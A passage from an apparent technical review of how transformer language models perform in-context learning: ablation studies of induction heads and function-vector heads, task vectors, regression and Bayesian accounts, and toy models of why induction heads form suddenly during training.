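The researchers reasoned that if induction heads were the main mechanism, the rise in token-loss difference should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys, and perhaps earlier than usual in deeper ones. If induction heads were one of several major mechanisms, part of the rise might come early and the rest at the usual time. The rise did appear in the one-layer model with smeared keys, but not in an ordinary one-layer model. It also came earlier in the two-layer model with smeared keys than in an ordinary one.

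This result answers some of the objections to the timing argument. The modified models and their controls had the same training schedule, so the schedule alone cannot have determined when the change happened. A one-layer model has no second layer to compose with, so learning to compose layers cannot explain its improvement.

The experiment does not isolate induction completely, because any head can use a smeared key. For instance, a head could use an association learned in training to attend to "Peace" only where it comes right after "Nobel". The experiment does show that a one-token shift in the keys is enough for a large rise in token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the rise. They present results only for modified models with one and two layers, and acknowledge that larger models may use additional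 mechanisms or come to rely on different ones as training continues.

### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues regard ablation as by far their best evidence. They removed one head at a time from the small models, at many points in training, and measured how the token-loss difference changed. From the start of the sudden change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models.

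The ablations kept every head's attention weights as they were in the intact model. With these weights fixed, each head in an attention-only model makes a nearly additive contribution to the logits, which ablation subtracts. The only other source of the logits is the direct path from the current token, which cannot use context, so the method comes close to dividing the token-loss difference among the heads. But it gives the induction head credit that belongs partly to the previous-token head, because the induction head still attends to the right position when the previous-token head is removed.

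For most other heads, removing the head made the token-loss difference larger. This happens because the measure is the loss at an early token minus the loss at a late one, and removing a head can raise the early loss more than the late loss. For example, if removing a head raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.2 nats and the loss at token 500 from 2.6 to only 2.65, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.55 nats, although the model has become worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues think that removing a head makes some tokens hard to predict in the ordinary way, but that late in a passage the model can still predict them from context.

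Ablation is weaker evidence in models with MLP layers, because heads then affect the output through neurons as well as directly. Ablating a head may push neurons out of their normal range even if the head carried nothing relevant. An MLP layer may also take input from two heads and work fairly well with either, so removing one at a time would understate the importance of both. The researchers could not explain some exceptions. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that was not an induction head changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the sudden change.

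### The case for large models

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than the size of the model. For these models, they relied on examples, the known mechanism, and resemblance to small models.

The example heads translate between languages and match categories of words, as well as copying random tokens. They make it plausible that one kind of head could serve many purposes, but the researchers found them by looking for interesting behaviour and tested only a few tasks. The examples do not show what share of the difference in token loss comes from such heads.

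Later work suggests that literal and approximate copying rely on different kinds of heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level ones, which copy whole words or other lexical units. The concept-level heads attend to the ends of words that span several tokens and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A model that writes "large" where the original has "big" keeps most of the meaning but has a high loss on that token. The same ablation can therefore look more destructive when scored by loss than when scored by meaning.

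The mechanism also gives a reason, without new measurements, to expect prediction to improve over a long context. An induction head works like a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the most similar earlier case and uses its outcome as the prediction. Such a search usually improves with more cases to choose from, so any model with working induction heads should predict better late in a text, though this argument doesn't show how much better. For two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues had a stronger argument because they saw only one other possible explanation, the simpler heads that copy tokens without looking at what came before them. One-layer models have those heads too, but their token-loss difference never rises much.

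The paper's last argument is that large and small models behave alike: every model with more than one layer goes through the sudden change, improves by about the same amount and forms induction heads. If large models used a different mechanism, we would expect a break somewhere in these measurements as the models grow. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that seemed to pass the behavioural test, which suggests that induction heads are not limited to one laboratory's models.

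Induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but most of those in the 24-layer and 40-layer models form in the first half of the network, where many later layers can process their output. Heads that match are also less sharply distinguished from heads that don't in the full-scale models. These differences don't contradict the hypothesis, but they make it riskier to assume that an ablation result from a small model would hold in a large one.

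Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for different kinds of model. Their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning were:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous change in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
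| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |
| Examples of abstract matching | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Resemblance to small models | No grade | No grade | Analogy |
| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to the improvement, the overall grade was strong and causal for both kinds of small model. For large models it was medium, with correlational and mechanistic support. For the claim that induction heads account for most of the improvement in large models, the overall grade was no higher than the grade for the timing argument alone.

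### Ablations in newer models

Researchers have since ablated induction heads in much larger models, usually by ranking the heads and removing the top-ranked ones together. Many of these experiments measure copying, which is only one thing that can make late tokens easier to predict. Saanum and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy on artificial token sequences in Qwen2.5 models.

Bajaj and colleagues ran their word-list test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, averaging over 5,000 random orders of the words. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probability of the correct word was 0.043 with the top induction head removed and 0.014 with the top 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads instead raised it to 0.069. The researchers suggest that some of the other heads normally work against copying.

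The base version of Gemma is a less convincing case. Its probability of 0.071 was the highest of any model. Removing the top 100 induction heads lowered it to 0.002, but removing 100 random heads lowered it almost as much, to 0.005. Removing 20 heads of either kind also had nearly the same effect, leaving 0.053 and 0.048. Most of the drop in this model therefore doesn't depend on the heads being induction heads.

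A second experiment by Bajaj and colleagues used a few-shot prompt, although the task was still literal copying. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by its repetition, and the model had to repeat the last list. The score was the probability that the model followed each letter it recalled with the correct next one. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, removing 50 induction heads lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing 50 induction heads lowered it from 0.97 to zero, and removing 50 random heads did not lower it.

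The contrast did not hold for every number of heads. Removing 100 random heads also reduced the Qwen model's score to zero. The base Llama model scored 0.46 after 25 random heads were removed, slightly worse than the 0.54 it scored after 25 induction heads were removed. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably enough to test. The experiments are good evidence that induction heads matter for copying in some current architectures, at least when the ablation is small enough to leave the rest of the model working.

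In their main experiments on word lists, the researchers removed a head's attention entirely. The probability of the correct word fell less when they instead replaced the head's attention scores with their mean, so that it attended evenly to the whole text. Ablating heads only in the upper or lower half of the network also had less effect than ablating the same number throughout, so the copying does not depend on one small group of neighbouring layers.

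The random heads in such experiments need to resemble the induction heads in other respects. Bajaj and colleagues required only that the random heads rank outside the top 300 by induction score, so they may come from different layers than the induction heads, where removing a head has different effects. Yin and Steinhardt, who measured token-loss difference directly, also ablated random heads from particular layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the same number of random heads as induction heads from each layer.

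Some heads with high induction scores are also function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown by the examples in a prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) therefore excludes the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads before ranking the rest by induction score. It measures loss on 10,000 web documents separately from few-shot performance, in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. The loss measurements bear directly on the 2022 hypothesis, whereas copying experiments test only part of it.

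### The MLP in the same layer

Ablating an induction head can make copying worse even if the head matters no more than the components around it. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) made this comparison in eight models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the largest with 410 million parameters. In each model he removed the head with the highest induction score and, in a separate test, the whole MLP in the same layer. He measured the damage to in-context learning on an artificial copying task, so this experiment too tests copying rather than token-loss difference on ordinary text.

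Removing the MLP did more damage than removing the top induction head in five of the eight models. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the MLP worsened the copying score by 2.16, and removing the head worsened it by 1.41. The head mattered more in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. These were also the only models in which removing it did significantly more damage than removing one of 24 random heads. In the standard GPT-2 model, removing the top induction head slightly improved the score.

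| Model | Damage from removing the head | Damage from removing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 |

The effects were small compared with the models' overall scores on the task. Removing the head hurt Pythia-160M the most, changing its score of 17.7 by 1.65, or about 9 per cent. Other heads can probably do most of the copying when one is missing. If so, removing only the top head would have little effect even if induction heads together did nearly all the copying.

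The comparison is also uneven, since an MLP is a whole sublayer and the head is one of 8 to 16 in its layer. Removing the MLP may hurt performance because the MLP takes part in copying, or because later layers depend on its output for almost everything. The experiment used random heads as a control but no MLPs from other layers, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes only that induction circuits contribute causally to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLP.

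A model can also copy with few induction heads if it has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying from the context. The rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, counting every head that scored above 0.3 on random sequences of length 128. The modified models still copied random sequences better. This fits the view that ordinary transformers form induction heads because they need to copy. It also means that the number of induction heads does not reliably indicate copying ability when architectures differ.

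## Which components learn a task from examples in the prompt?

Suppose a prompt lists "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Egypt: Cairo", then ends with "Peru:". An induction head at the last colon would match the earlier colons and raise the probability of Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, which are all wrong. No head can copy "Lima" because it isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that it should name a capital, then recall a fact it learned in training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) call such tasks abstractive, and call tasks whose answer appears in the prompt extractive.

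### Extracting a task as a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that tell the rest of the model which task to perform. For the capitals task, their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that show countries with their capitals. Record each head's output at the last position and average it over the prompts. The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common, including the task.
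2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt so that it pairs France with Cairo, Japan with Paris and Egypt with Tokyo. The examples no longer follow a rule, and "Lima" becomes less likely after "Peru:".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of "Lima" is the head's score on this prompt.
4. Repeat this for every head, over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest average scores.
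5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on the capitals task. The sum is the function vector for naming capitals.
6. Give the model only "Peru:", add the function vector to the residual stream at the last position, and see whether it answers "Lima".

The score in step 3 is

score = P(Lima | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(Lima | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06. This is activation patching, but it uses an activation averaged over many runs instead of one from a single run.

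In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads and added their vector at layer 9 of 28. This raised average accuracy without any examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent across six tasks, including naming capitals. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The tests included only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples, so these figures measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores.

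The vector also works on prompts in a different format from the originals. When GPT-J continued sentences such as "The word 'x', means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the right antonym from 1.5 to 55 per cent.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson developed a related method at about the same time, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Their prompts put an arrow between each input and its output, and they took the whole residual stream at the last arrow instead of selecting heads. Under the criterion in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the method succeeds if inserting the vector makes the model more accurate than it is without examples and brings it close to its few-shot accuracy. The vector comes from a prompt with a different query from the test, so it cannot simply supply the test answer.

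Selecting heads appears to help, since accuracy without examples reached only 9.5 per cent when Todd and colleagues instead added an average of the whole stream from one layer of GPT-J. The selection also has to depend on the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that vectors from heads chosen only for their large outputs never worked for capitals. It also reports that adding each head's vector at the head's own layer gave an average score of 0.57, compared with 0.44 for adding their sum at one layer.

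### What the vector leaves to other components

A function vector specifies the task, but other components carry it out. Todd and colleagues found that the vector's effect fell sharply when they added it in late layers. If the vector contained the answer, adding it late should have worked too, so they infer that it triggers computations in the layers that follow.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B with sequences of the form A B A, in which the third item repeats the first. Adding a function vector, multiplied by 25, raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.5 per cent, so size alone did not explain the gain. With the function vector still added, disabling nine later heads that read out the answer reduced accuracy to 13 per cent.

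Translation shows more clearly how the work is divided between heads, because the model must identify both a word and a language. Feucht and colleagues had found concept-level induction heads by patching a head's output just before a multi-token word and checking whether the word's second token became more likely. They then patched the outputs of 80 such heads in Llama-2-7B from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model tended to produce the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads from one translation prompt into another changed the output word's language but not its meaning.

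The concept-level heads therefore supply the word, and the function-vector heads supply the task to perform on it. The token-level heads have a third role, in verbatim copying. When Feucht and colleagues asked models to reproduce a list of ten items, ablating token-level heads stopped them from copying nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms largely intact. Ablating concept-level heads did the reverse. The results were less clear in Pythia-6.9B than in the other three models.

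One head can have more than one of these roles. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had by far the highest function-vector score. An experimenter who ablates that head cannot tell which of its roles the model needed.

### Ablating one kind of head and sparing the other

Adding a function vector tests whether it is enough to make a model perform a task. To test which heads models need when the prompt does contain examples, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2.

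They scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, so that no head could look important just because they had selected it on the same task. Eleven of the test tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection, and four were variations on tasks in it. In the other four, the model had to track which attribute belonged to which entity. They again used mean ablation.

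Yin and Steinhardt classified the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score as function-vector heads. This gives about 20 heads of each kind in a model with 1,024. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

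This correlation matters because the researchers removed up to 20 per cent of the heads, and the more they removed from the top of one ranking, the more they also removed from the top of the other. In the first round of ablations, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did.

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations, but when removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score and took the next one on the list. When removing function-vector heads, they likewise skipped the top 2 per cent by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused large drops, and the gap between the two widened with model size.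 In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

The comparison with random heads may be slightly too favourable to this conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt describe their baseline as randomly sampled heads and do not mention excluding function-vector heads, as they did when ablating induction heads. A random 10 per cent of heads would include about a tenth of the function-vector heads, and ablating those would reduce performance. A baseline with the same exclusion might show that induction heads have a small effect of their own. It would not change the finding that function-vector heads matter far more.

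The ranking was reversed on token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

A set of function-vector heads may also contain heads with opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples, and found that some supported the correct answer and others opposed it. Ablating both kinds together would understate how much the model depends on the supporting heads.

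### Why earlier ablations favoured induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had concluded nearly the opposite. They tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on artificial classification tasks. In one task, the model had to label a group of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. Other tasks used letters in the form A B B B or A B C B A, or pairs of words such as a fruit followed by an animal.

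They used mean ablation on the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores. The controls were random heads from the same layers. Accuracy in Llama-3-8B with ten examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent, was:

| Task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
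| Recursion (A B B B) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (A B C B A) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs (fruit, animal) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

In this model, 1 per cent is about ten heads. Removing them also took away much of the benefit of examples on ordinary language tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing these heads cut the gain from ten examples by 64 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for removing random heads.

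In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found similar damage in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing three or more induction heads lowered the model's accuracy on patterned letter sequences by 75 to 77 percentage points. With three heads removed, however, its accuracy on random sequences rose. A bias towards the "no pattern" label would produce both changes, so the drop on patterned sequences alone exaggerates the loss of ability. Removing more heads made some outputs unusable, which suggests more general damage.

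Yin and Steinhardt offer three reasons why their results disagree with earlier work. First, Olsson and colleagues measured token-loss difference, which depends on different heads than accuracy does. Second, they studied small models, in which the two kinds of head may matter about equally. These two reasons do not apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Third, induction and function-vector scores are correlated, and Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this, so some of the heads they removed may have mattered because they encoded the task.

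The kind of task probably also matters. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the correct label always appears among the examples, so a model can answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks come from or imitate Todd and colleagues' collection, much of which is abstractive, meaning that the answer does not appear in the prompt. Induction heads could be essential for choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" but contribute little to naming the capital of Peru. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule would help distinguish these explanations.

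One of Crosbie and Shutova's results seems to support induction more directly. They left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier in the prompt. When they did this to 1 per cent of heads, accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3 per cent, almost as low as when they removed the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention usually did more harm than removing the heads.

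This shows that the heads depend on what they read from those positions, but it doesn't show that they copy it. In the letter tasks, the blocked positions were the labels, colons and line breaks. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so the same block would also cut a function-vector head off from its input.

### Heads that change during training

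Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of the seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction.

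They propose two explanations:

- **Replacement:** induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model to learn the function-vector mechanism, which then takes over because it works better.
- **Combination:** function-vector heads perform induction along with something else, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses.

The replacement account fits the order of events, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The ablations are evidence against the combination account. If function-vector heads depended on combining the two mechanisms, those with little induction behaviour should matter less, yet removing them did a lot of damage.

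Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, long before strong function-vector heads formed. Function-vector heads therefore cannot explain the earliest gains, unless weak ones are already useful. Induction may drive few-shot learning at first and become less important later.

### Training a model that rarely copies

If induction heads are a necessary step towards function-vector heads, preventing induction heads from forming should also prevent abstractive learning. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that a simple copying rule would have predicted. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" had already occurred, they left out "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens.

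The treatment suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 13.3 per cent for the treated model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop. Over the course of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads exceeded an induction score of 0.8 at least once, compared with one head in the treated model.

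Abstractive learning still developed. Over 34 tasks with five examples each, the treated model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the answer, the treated model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. The ordinary model had apparently been copying some of its answers from the examples, which lowered its score when the answer wasn't there. Both models began to improve on this stricter test at about the same point in training.

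Function-vector heads also formed in the treated model, and removing them damaged its performance. This is strong evidence against a version of the replacement account in which function-vector heads can develop only from a full set of strong induction heads. A few weak induction heads may still help, since the treatment did not eliminate them completely. The models also did poorly on some tasks, with only 4 to 6 per cent accuracy on word translation, and the main comparison used one training run per condition. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

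The same experiment helps explain why few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference diverge. Token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model but worsened over training in the treated model. When Şahin and colleagues measured it only at positions where copying would not give the right token, the sudden rise disappeared. Much of the token-loss difference on ordinary text therefore reflects literal repetition.

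Suppressing copying does not give a model an abstractive ability that it did not learn in training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) studied a task in which SmolLM2-360M copied the nearest available ending instead of working out the correct answer. The experimenters trained ten heads that favoured copying to stop attending to that ending. Their attention to it almost disappeared, but the model still never produced the correct answer.

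### Models that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model acquires its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The baseline had 36 separate layers from the start. The depth-grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four, after which the copies trained independently. The looped model ran a block of eight layers twice on every pass, so it performed 36 layers of computation with 28 distinct layers.

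Under the exclusion rule from Yin and Steinhardt, all three models showed the same overall pattern. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance on the 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more. But removing larger fractions of the induction heads lowered both measures further in the grown and looped models than in the baseline. Induction heads therefore matter more for few-shot learning in some models of this size than in others.

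A possible reason is that duplicating layers copied a working mechanism into many parts of the grown model. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads that already behaved as induction heads in the original four-layer network. In the looped model, strong induction heads likewise recurred each time the shared block ran.

The researchers also removed 9 per cent of the heads and measured how much the loss rose at each position in a context of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads initially raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, and this increase then stayed roughly constant. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position, as we would expect if a longer text gives those heads more earlier passages to match. It eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models, but remained smaller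 throughout in the baseline.

These curves suggest why function-vector heads have little effect on token-loss difference. If removing them raises the loss about equally at tokens 50 and 500, the difference between the two losses barely changes. A small effect on token-loss difference is therefore poor evidence that a head contributes little to prediction.

### In-context learning as regression or Bayesian inference

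Other researchers describe in-context learning by the calculation it performs, without starting from particular heads. On one account, the model fits a small regression to the examples as it reads them. Suppose the examples are number pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the model has to find a weight w such that y = wx. Gradient descent, the method by which neural networks usually learn, starts from a guess and adjusts it to reduce the squared error. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives

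w = η · sum of yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is

η · sum of yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head without the softmax can compute this sum if its keys are the xᵢ, its values are the yᵢ and its query is x. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for y = 2x. The head produces the same result as one training step without changing the model's weights.

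*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* cites evidence from restricted regression settings that transformers can learn computations of this kind. Dai and colleagues, whom Crosbie and Shutova cite, extended the idea to pretrained GPT models and argued that examples in a prompt act as implicit fine-tuning. Pretrained language models differ greatly from the regression settings, since their heads use the softmax and they process words such as country names rather than numbers on a line. To establish the account for a pretrained model, researchers would need to find activations that represent w and show that changing them alters the answers as the regression predicts.

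The Bayesian account holds that a model learns many tasks in training and uses the examples to infer which one applies. The probability of each task is proportional to

P(task) × P(y₁ | x₁, task) × P(y₂ | x₂, task) × …

Suppose a prompt's task is equally likely to be naming a country's capital or naming its largest city. An example that pairs France with Paris fits both tasks, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The next example pairs Australia with Canberra, which has a probability of 0.95 under the capital task and 0.01 under the largest-city task. This raises the probability of the capital task from 0.5 to 0.99.

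A function vector might represent the result of such an inference. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) directly supports this idea with a transformer trained on artificial sequences, each generated by one of a fixed set of random processes. An attention head in the second layer produced a vector from which a linear probe could read the probability of each process given the sequence so far. But this model was trained on only a limited number of well-defined tasks, so the correct probabilities are much easier to determine than for a model trained on the web.

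The regression account could also accommodate a function vector, because *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples, and the regression weight w is also such a sum. More than one of the accounts can be true, because they describe different levels in Marr's framework. Bayesian inference describes the problem and its ideal solution, gradient descent is an algorithm, and attention heads belong to the implementation.

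Some results from pretrained models bear indirectly on the two accounts. When the answers in the examples were shuffled, GPT-J still answered 39.1 per cent of Todd and colleagues' queries correctly, compared with 5.5 per cent without examples. A regression fitted to mismatched pairs should learn the wrong rule, but a model that recognises familiar tasks can infer a good deal from a list of countries and a list of capitals. Crosbie and Shutova's results with the labels "Foo" and "Bar" are evidence against task recognition. A model is unlikely to have learned in training that "Foo" means a repeated pair of letters, yet Llama-3-8B labelled 91 per cent of the sequences correctly after ten examples. The Bayesian account can explain this as recognising a known task only if "attach these arbitrary labels to these categories" counts as one of the tasks the model already knew.

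## Why do induction heads form, and why suddenly?

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would lower the loss with all other weights fixed. This makes an induction circuit hard to start. A previous-token head lowers the loss only if a later head uses its records, and searching for those records barely lowers the loss while few of them exist. Even a perfect match doesn't help until the model predicts the token it finds.

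A toy model shows how this dependence can produce a plateau and then a sharp drop. Let a, b and c be the strengths of three parts, and suppose that the output is their product, which should equal 1:

loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then increases a at the rate

(1 − abc) · bc

and likewise for b and c. When all three are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. When all three are 0.5, it is about 0.22, so each part speeds up the others as it grows. Starting from 0.1, the loss takes 8.1 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, but only 1.4 more to fall to 0.04. If b and c are 1 from the start, a grows at the rate 1 − a and the loss falls at once, with no plateau.

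In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a three-vector version of this model. They proved that its plateau comes from a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss still falls in some directions. Training that starts near such a point leaves it slowly.

Some networks pass several saddle points one after another during training, so their loss alternates between plateaus and drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that theorists have proved this for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but not for the whole training of deeper networks. According to *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the results for transformers need strong assumptions, such as starting weights close to zero. Other theories also predict sudden formation. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026),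 a review, cites Bayesian models of attention in which copying heads appear abruptly. A sudden drop in loss is therefore not enough to confirm the explanation based on dependent parts. Researchers have tested that explanation on small tasks where they can follow each part.

### Counting symbols, then pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each training sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model could not memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

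Suppose there are two symbols and the context is "a b a a b a". A model could predict the next symbol in three ways:

- **Uniform guess:** b has a probability of 1/2.
- **Single-symbol counts:** b makes up two of the six symbols. With one added to each symbol's count, its probability is (2 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 3/8.
- **Pair counts:** the last symbol is a, and b followed two of the three earlier a's. With the same addition, its probability is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 3/5.

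Adding one to each count gives the exact Bayesian estimate for pair counts if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, but only an approximation for single-symbol counts. An induction head can count pairs by attending equally to every symbol that came right after an earlier *a*. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

Their two-layer attention-only models went through the three strategies in this order. The loss fell quickly, levelled off near the loss of single-symbol counting, then fell quickly again to near the best possible value. During the second drop, the models' predicted probabilities moved away from those of single-symbol counting and towards those of pair counting. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second layer to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In one-layer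 models, the second drop never occurred. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through an additional stage.

Edelman and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests why single-symbol counting comes first. The model's first layer initially attends evenly to all earlier positions, so each position's record contains a trace of the previous symbol mixed with everything else. That trace is enough for the first step of gradient descent to push the second layer towards matching, but the same step wrongly pushes the first layer mainly towards the current symbol. The first layer comes to favour the previous position only at the second step, when matching is partly in place. If matching develops slowly, the first layer favours the current symbol while the second attends almost evenly, and together they count single symbols. The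 evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in full transformers.

Learning to use single-symbol counts may also delay learning the better strategy, which uses pair counts. As evidence, Edelman and colleagues point to transformers that learned much faster when trained on chains where single-symbol counts were no better than a uniform guess, even when tested on the original kind of chain. But pair counts are the only source of improvement in the altered chains, so the training signal for them may also be stronger.

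### Why the previous-token head comes last

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order of events for a slightly different task, in which the model reads N pairs of items and labels and then has to give the label of one of the items. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training a simplified two-layer transformer on this task changes only 19 independent quantities, however large the model. In their experiments only three of these grew large: one for attending to the previous token, one for matching and one for outputting the matched label. A model in which only these three could change learned slightly faster than one with all 19.

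The three quantities grow in reverse order of their place in the circuit:

1. **Output:** before any attention has formed, the second layer returns an average of the whole context. That average contains the correct label, so passing it to the output already lowers the loss a little. This takes time proportional to N, because each label's share of the average shrinks as N grows.
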